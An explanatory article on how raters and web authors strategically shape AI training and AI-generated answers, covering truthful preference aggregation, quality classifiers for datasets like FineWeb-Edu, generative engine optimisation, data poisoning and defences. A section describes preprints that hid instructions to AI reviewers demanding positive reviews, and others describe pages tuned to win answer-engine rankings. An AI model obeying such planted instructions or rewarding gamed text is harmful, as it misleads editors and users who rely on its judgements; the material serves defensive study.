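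Experiments tested the mechanism with Llama 2 7B models trained for two simulated groups, such as one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. With payments, honest reporting was the best strategy in every case tested. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie, and the provider chose from a limited set of blended models.

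The people giving their preferences pay the developer, so the payments suit clients who already pay for a service. A contractor is unlikely to accept a job where she is charged for influencing the result. Measuring value in money also gives more say to a department with a bigger budget.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

Raters who report dishonestly can also lose future influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) consider raters who report the probability that one answer is better than another. The paper's examples of exaggeration are users who rate everything 0 or 10 to move an average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

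In their method, the developer later learns which answer was actually better and multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights change. With several questions in a round, the developer uses the average squared error. A rater who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if she says so, 0.28 if she says 80% and 0.40 if she says 100%. She keeps the most weight by being honest.

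Less careful scoring can encourage raters to exaggerate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets a rater's weight to 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything above that. A rater who is 60% confident expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 80%.

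Over time, the combined reports become nearly as accurate as those of the best single rater. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, their total squared error exceeds the best rater's by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee can take a long time to become useful. After a year of weekly rounds with 50 raters, the bound on the average excess is still 0.58, while answering 50% to every question would give a squared error of only 0.25.

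The method also needs an outcome to check reports against. The 2026 paper uses tasks such as predicting traffic, where road sensors later record the answer, and notes that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks such a check. No later measurement will show how cautious a chatbot should have been. If the developer uses the majority's view as the outcome, raters will predict that view instead of reporting their own.

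Kleine Buening and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that people care about the finished model rather than their own weight. A rater could report accurately for months to build up weight, then use it on the one topic she wants to influence. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raters only want as much weight as possible.

Whether the median is safe from manipulation also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan (2024) assume that each rater wants the developer to pick their own report. Under that assumption, the median is no longer strategyproof, and everyone reporting the same arbitrary number is an equilibrium. The raters at 2, 4 and 9 were honest because they cared about where the model ended up, not whose report was picked.

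### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who include the social choice researcher Ariel Procaccia, suggest judging a model by its effects on people instead of by its settings. For each question $z$ it will face, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between two possible answers and $p_z$ the chance that the model gives the first one. The model's *impact* is the average over all questions of

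$$\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)$$

A person's benefit is how much better off she is than if the model tossed coins. It equals the sum of the parts of the impact, each multiplied by her weight on that feature. Because this sum is linear in the impact, finding the model with the highest total benefit is a linear optimisation problem.

This makes it easy to check a simple alternative, in which raters vote on each question and the developer ignores how strongly they feel. If more votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it, no rater gains by voting against her real preference. One such rule follows the choice of a rater picked at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer can usually train a single model with the same average effects, instead of keeping a separate model for each person.

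Following a randomly chosen rater can give poor results because it ignores how strongly each rater cares. Suppose nine raters would each gain 1 if a model gave answer A instead of B, and a tenth would lose 20. Following a random rater gives A 90% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, its total benefit is (9 − 20) × (0.9 − 0.5), or −4.4, while always giving B would be worth 5.5. But if a rule added up reported strengths, any of the nine could get A by claiming a gain of 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with linear preferences like these, following a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

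They then calculated the results for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 annotators. Following a random rater lost some of the achievable welfare, but the extreme case didn't arise. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, this rule also gave the most equal results of the three they compared, although some people still ended up worse off than with coin tosses. They assumed that people had answered honestly, so the results measure how the rule affects welfare, but not whether people would try to manipulate it.

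The same framework can guarantee that nobody's benefit falls below a chosen floor. To do this, it gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. People would then have a reason to exaggerate how much a model harms them, much as Ana did.

### Who wants to steer a model?

One objection to this theory is that most paid contractors probably care far more about keeping the work than about the final model. Katya didn't know whose model she was training, which would have made it hard to steer. A contractor on a project with hundreds of others also has little influence, and the one who told Cox about picking the worst answers seemed to accept this. Wojtowicz and colleagues themselves write that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, though they expect it to become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions. For most contractors, the developer should worry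 about pay and grading first. The exceptions may be topics on which raters have strong political or moral views, and projects that train a model to do the raters' own jobs.

The assumption that people want to steer the model fits client organisations best. They know which model they will get, they have to use it, and there may be only a few of them. A hospital that supplies a third of the preferences can move the result far more than one of a thousand raters can, and it has the resources to work out how. Advocacy groups invited to comment on a model's behaviour also care about the result and can coordinate their members' reports. Individual users have some interest in the next version of a chatbot, but each has little influence unless many act together or one person controls many accounts.

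Some evidence suggests that people will pay to influence an AI system. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Communications of the ACM reports that participants who believed their choices would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though this cost them money. The researchers also removed a webcam icon from the screen, in case people were behaving better because they felt watched. According to Government Technology, participants still gave up money, and they played the same way two or three days later, after being told that they were no longer training an AI.

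These participants weren't comparing chatbot answers, and no reward model graded them. The researchers also didn't ask about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about what the AI would learn. They kept rejecting such offers after the training stopped, which fits that explanation, since people who only wanted to teach the AI had no reason to continue. But it could also be a habit they picked up while trying to teach it.

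Treiman and colleagues point out in *Opting In?* (2026) that telling people about AI training, as privacy rules increasingly require, may change how they behave and who agrees to take part. A developer therefore can't assume that users who know about the training will give the same feedback as those who don't.

Some people may want to damage a model, not just pull it towards their own tastes. Research on manipulated user feedback treats this mainly as a security problem, in which attackers supply part of the data. A strategyproof rule works by making honesty serve people's own preferences, so it isn't designed for these attackers. Developers who learn from open user feedback also need to limit how much any account can contribute and check for coordinated accounts.

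Even a rule that gets every rater to report honestly only combines the views of the people the developer asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't learn society's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the people the model will serve, but a handful of paying clients may not represent them.

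Developers can test whether their raters are trying to steer the model. They could tell a random half of the raters which product their choices will shape, keep pay and instructions the same, and compare the two groups' answers on topics where people have strong views. If the informed group chooses more extreme answers or becomes unusually consistent, the developer has a reason to switch from averages to medians or votes. The groups should work on separate projects, because Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that a rater who has been told she is training an AI may keep behaving as if she were, even when she no longer is.

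## Handling authors who write for automated selection

Much of a language model's training text comes from people the developer has never dealt with. Someone publishes a recipe, a lecture or a product page, a crawler copies it, and a program decides whether to keep it. These authors never agreed to produce training data, and some don't want to. But many do write with programs that evaluate their work in mind, such as search engines or chatbots that cite web pages.

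### From a web page to a training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, document one route in detail:

1. Take copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and extract the main text.
2. Drop adult sites, pages that aren't in English and pages with a lot of repetition.
3. Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot.
4. Drop pages that fail simple rules of form, such as those where hardly any lines end in punctuation.

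This left a dataset called FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 of its pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller program, a *quality classifier*, to imitate those scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

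The share of tokens kept depends heavily on the cut-off. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%. The filter also improves results on the usual tests. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on a set of science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, for example to train the model described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

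No person judged the pages at any stage of this scoring. The classifier had an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had scored at least 3 with the share of pages scored at least 3 that the classifier accepted. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) prints an adapted version of the scoring instructions, which awards points for factual content, recognisable structure, simple language and good explanation. An author could supply most of these without getting the facts right.

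Other classifiers use different standards of quality. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses one trained on example instructions for chatbots and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. An older dataset, used for GPT-2, included only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net votes. A page written to meet one of these standards might not meet another.

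### When competing authors converge

Authors don't compete with each other when a classifier accepts every page that meets its pass mark, but they do when a recommendation system or an answer engine shows only a few pages. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) model this competition for readers in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*. Each author chooses the quality and type of their page, and the system shows each reader the page that suits them best.

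Take two authors and two readers, one who wants clear explanations and one who wants data. A page serves the first reader to degree $x$ and the second to degree $y$, and it costs

$$(x^2+y^2)^{\beta/2}$$

measured in units of what one reader is worth. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly extra quality becomes expensive. A page that serves one reader to degree 1 costs 1, while a page that serves both to degree 1 costs $2^{\beta/2}$. Below $\beta=2$ this is less than twice as much, so authors write for both readers at once. Above 2 it is more than twice as much, and they start to specialise.

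| $\beta$ | Cost of serving both readers | What the authors write | Average spending | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | The same even mix | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | The same even mix | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Different mixes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 16 | Different mixes | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Neither author can settle on one page, because if the two pages tied, either author could win both readers with a tiny improvement. When both write the same mix, they vary how much they spend, anywhere from 0 to 2, and competition leaves them no profit. When $\beta$ is 4, they both spend 0.5 and vary the mix instead. The author who leans further towards explanation wins the first reader and the other author wins the second, so each keeps half of what one reader is worth.

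Tastes are rarely this far apart. If the angle between the two readers' tastes is $\theta$, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that authors converge on one kind of page as long as $\beta$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

This is 2 for unrelated tastes (90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°, regardless of the number of authors. Applied to graders instead of readers, the formula suggests that several AI systems with similar tastes will get much the same writing as one. But the model leaves out gaming such as padded answers, because it assumes that the system measures every page's real value to every reader.

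### Rewriting pages for answer engines

Answer engines such as ChatGPT's search and Perplexity find web pages, write an answer and cite some of the pages. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term *generative engine optimisation* for making a page more prominent in these answers. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of them and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the start. An unedited page had a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and adding citations to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it to 17.7%.

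The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is the source of a widely repeated claim that such rewriting increases visibility by 40%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that the page was already among the five sources, so the experiment did not test whether an engine would find it. The experiment also did not strictly require the added facts to be true. In one example, a rewrite that inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots raised a page's visibility by 65.5%.

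Shares of an answer add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the share of the page that Google ranked fifth rose by 115% and that of the top page fell by 30%. They saw this as good news for small publishers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of rewriting in six areas, from retail to news, and measured how early the engine cited the page. Only 3 of the 54 combinations brought a significant improvement. In retail, the best method moved a page up by 0.36 places, while putting the page first among the sources moved it up by 2.77. The gains from rewriting also shrank towards zero as more authors used the same method.

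Field data support this. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, using small models from three companies. Pages with a question-and-answer block got 18% more citations than pages without one. But the sites that use these blocks are popular for other reasons, and the difference disappeared among pages of the same site. Pages that matched the wording of people's questions did get more citations. Even so, for ChatGPT, page properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of a site, while whether its own search retrieved a page explained 32%. Anyone who studied successful pages to learn what gets cited could easily copy features that make no difference.

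Persistent tuning can work much better than fixed recipes. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of a product with the same specifications, so a version could win only through its text, a price difference of at most 0.2%, or luck. One version came from CORE, a method that keeps revising a page in response to the rankings it gets, including ChatGPT's. ChatGPT ranked this version first for 76% of brands, Grok for 68% and Gemini for 66%, compared with the 17% expected by chance. This is fairly pure gaming, since none of the products was better than the others. However, the researchers gave the engines the pages' addresses, so the engines didn't have to find them.

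The tuning didn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, usually put CORE's version last and the unedited one first or second. Another method, which added statistics, put invented or unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions. Kong and colleagues moved every page with such numbers to the bottom, but this helped CORE, another kind of gaming. Its share of first places on ChatGPT in an equal-price test rose from 82.5% to 86.3%.

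### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In 2025, readers discovered that some researchers had put instructions in their papers for any language model asked to review them, sometimes in white text that a person wouldn't see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such preprints. Most asked the model for a positive review, some asked it to recommend acceptance, and three listed strengths for it to praise.

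These authors could not have known whether a model would review their work, so they acted on the suspicion that one would. It's unclear whether they gained anything. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions but could not show an effect, because the model rated the paper very highly without it. The 18 cases are only the ones that people found, and they don't show how many authors chose ordinary, visible wording to please an AI reviewer.

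A developer can filter out hidden text by giving its grader only the text a human reader would see. Visible flattery of the grader is harder to remove. Martinez suggests judging any optimised page by whether its facts remain true, its evidence is real, it informs rather than giving a model instructions, and it is open about commercial interests.

### Do authors write for training filters?

There is very little direct evidence that authors write for the automated selection of training data. The nearest cases involve text that was written for other reasons and then collected. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on a set of Arabic language models, reports that advertising and pages written for search engines had passed the first two rounds of filtering. The people who wrote that text were trying to attract customers.

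Some people want worthless text to get into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, including one that generates an endless maze of meaningless pages. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 of these pages, and one of the 36 was in the finished dataset. That is a low rate, and nobody had tuned the page to the filter. But the paper also found that filters like FineWeb's don't distinguish such text from sound text of the same kind.

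Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated outsiders adding slanted comments to other people's pages. An open filtering pipeline passed 5.5% of these pages, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filter scores whole pages, so a short passage hardly changes the score. The simulation used only one pipeline, and it shows that slanted comments can get through the filter, not that people are using this method.

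Authors also have little reason to aim at these filters today, because they don't learn whether a page passed and aren't paid if it did. The answer-engine studies involve visible rankings and possible sales, so they are a poor guide to how many authors would target these filters, but they suggest what could happen if developers began paying by quality score. The commercial motive may also be growing. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page, which suggests that companies benefit from being in a model's memory.

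A developer could check for adaptation directly by looking at scores near the cut-off. FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores, so a page with a raw score just above 2.5 passes. If authors are editing pages to pass, unusually few pages should score just below 2.5 and unusually many just above it, and snapshots taken before the dataset came out in 2024 should not show this pattern. A general change in style, such as more AI-assisted writing, would shift the scores without creating a dip just below the cut-off.

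### Comparing the defences

| Defence | How authors could get round it | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score the source as well as the page | Buy a respected site or post on one | New and small sites |
| Use several classifiers | Write to what the classifiers have in common | People with an unusual style or subject |
| Have people audit accepted pages | Make errors that only an expert would notice | People whose dialect or field the auditors don't know |
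| Check provenance | Fake a byline or a history | Anonymous writers and open forums |
| Pay for later usefulness | Write to the tests that measure usefulness | People who cover what the tests leave out |

Scoring sources is harder to game than scoring pages, because a reputation takes time to build. The *Fanar* team had annotators judge 20 articles from each of the most common sites. A sample of 20 is enough to identify a bad site, but it can miss the bad articles on a mixed one. If a tenth of a site's articles are worthless, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none of them. A site's score also covers text from anyone who can post there, including the commenters in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

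**Several classifiers** help if they make different mistakes. *CuraWeb* (2026) requires a page to pass separate marks for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which cut its collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. But all four scores come from the same model, so a page that wrongly gets a high score on one may well get high scores on the others. Adding checks also removes more good pages. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of good pages, together they reject 34%. Combining models from different companies would be better, given how differently Claude and ChatGPT ranked the same product pages.

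Classifiers trained on similar examples can also share a bias. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. A second filter of this kind would exclude the same people again.

**Human audits** work best when the auditor has something to check against. In the live-web study, all three reviewers agreed on 49 of the 50 product descriptions they compared with specifications, but few web pages come with a specification. An audit can estimate how much of a dataset is bad, though it can't clean billions of pages. If 300 randomly chosen pages are all sound, the share of bad pages is probably below 1%. Auditors should also read some rejected pages, because they can't tell from the accepted ones who is being shut out.

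A text's **provenance** is who wrote it and how it got onto the page. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, trusting pages less if anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots to see what users have added recently. All three would count against active question-and-answer forums, which may contain some of the most useful text on the web.

**Paying for later usefulness** comes closest to rewarding what the developer wants, but usefulness is hard to measure. Penedo and colleagues compared filters by training some 70 models on the filtered data, which used about 80,000 hours of processor time, or over 1,100 hours per model. This method can show whether a large source helps, but the effect of a single page would be too small to measure. The choice of tests also determines what counts as useful. FineWeb-Edu improves scores on exam-style questions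 and contains relatively less about business, entertainment and travel, so writers on those subjects would earn less however good they were.

A developer can also have a model rewrite every page before training, as *Recycling the Web* does to improve quality. Rewriting removes the reward for writing in a particular style but leaves false claims largely in place. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of planted opinions survived rewriting.

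If a developer can use only two of these measures, random audits of both accepted and rejected pages are a sensible first choice because they show whether there is a problem and whom the filter hurts. Classifiers from unrelated model families are a reasonable second choice. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion can penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly, and that lax filters favour companies that can produce text in bulk.

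### Why raters' contracts rarely transfer

Gold questions, repeated pairs and peer prediction depend on the developer choosing the tasks, knowing who did them and being able to withhold pay. But authors choose their own subjects, usually write about each one once, may be anonymous and receive nothing the developer could withhold.

A developer's reward can have only a limited effect when the author's income comes from elsewhere. A shop that earns $50 from each customer who finds it through a chatbot won't change its page for a few cents of training royalties. Other authors may be losing income because of AI. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a cited source, while 15% clicked a result when there was no summary. These authors can stop writing or block crawlers,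 so a developer risks losing good text as well as collecting bad text. Martinez describes a theoretical model in which citations and payment together keep authors producing, though the result depends on the model's assumptions.

When a developer licenses text from a publisher, their contract can provide for audits, corrections and payment by source, and a large archive may be big enough for the developer to measure how useful it is. But the publisher knows that it is selling training data, and if the price depends on a classifier's score, it has a motive to write for the classifier that ordinary web authors have so far mostly lacked.
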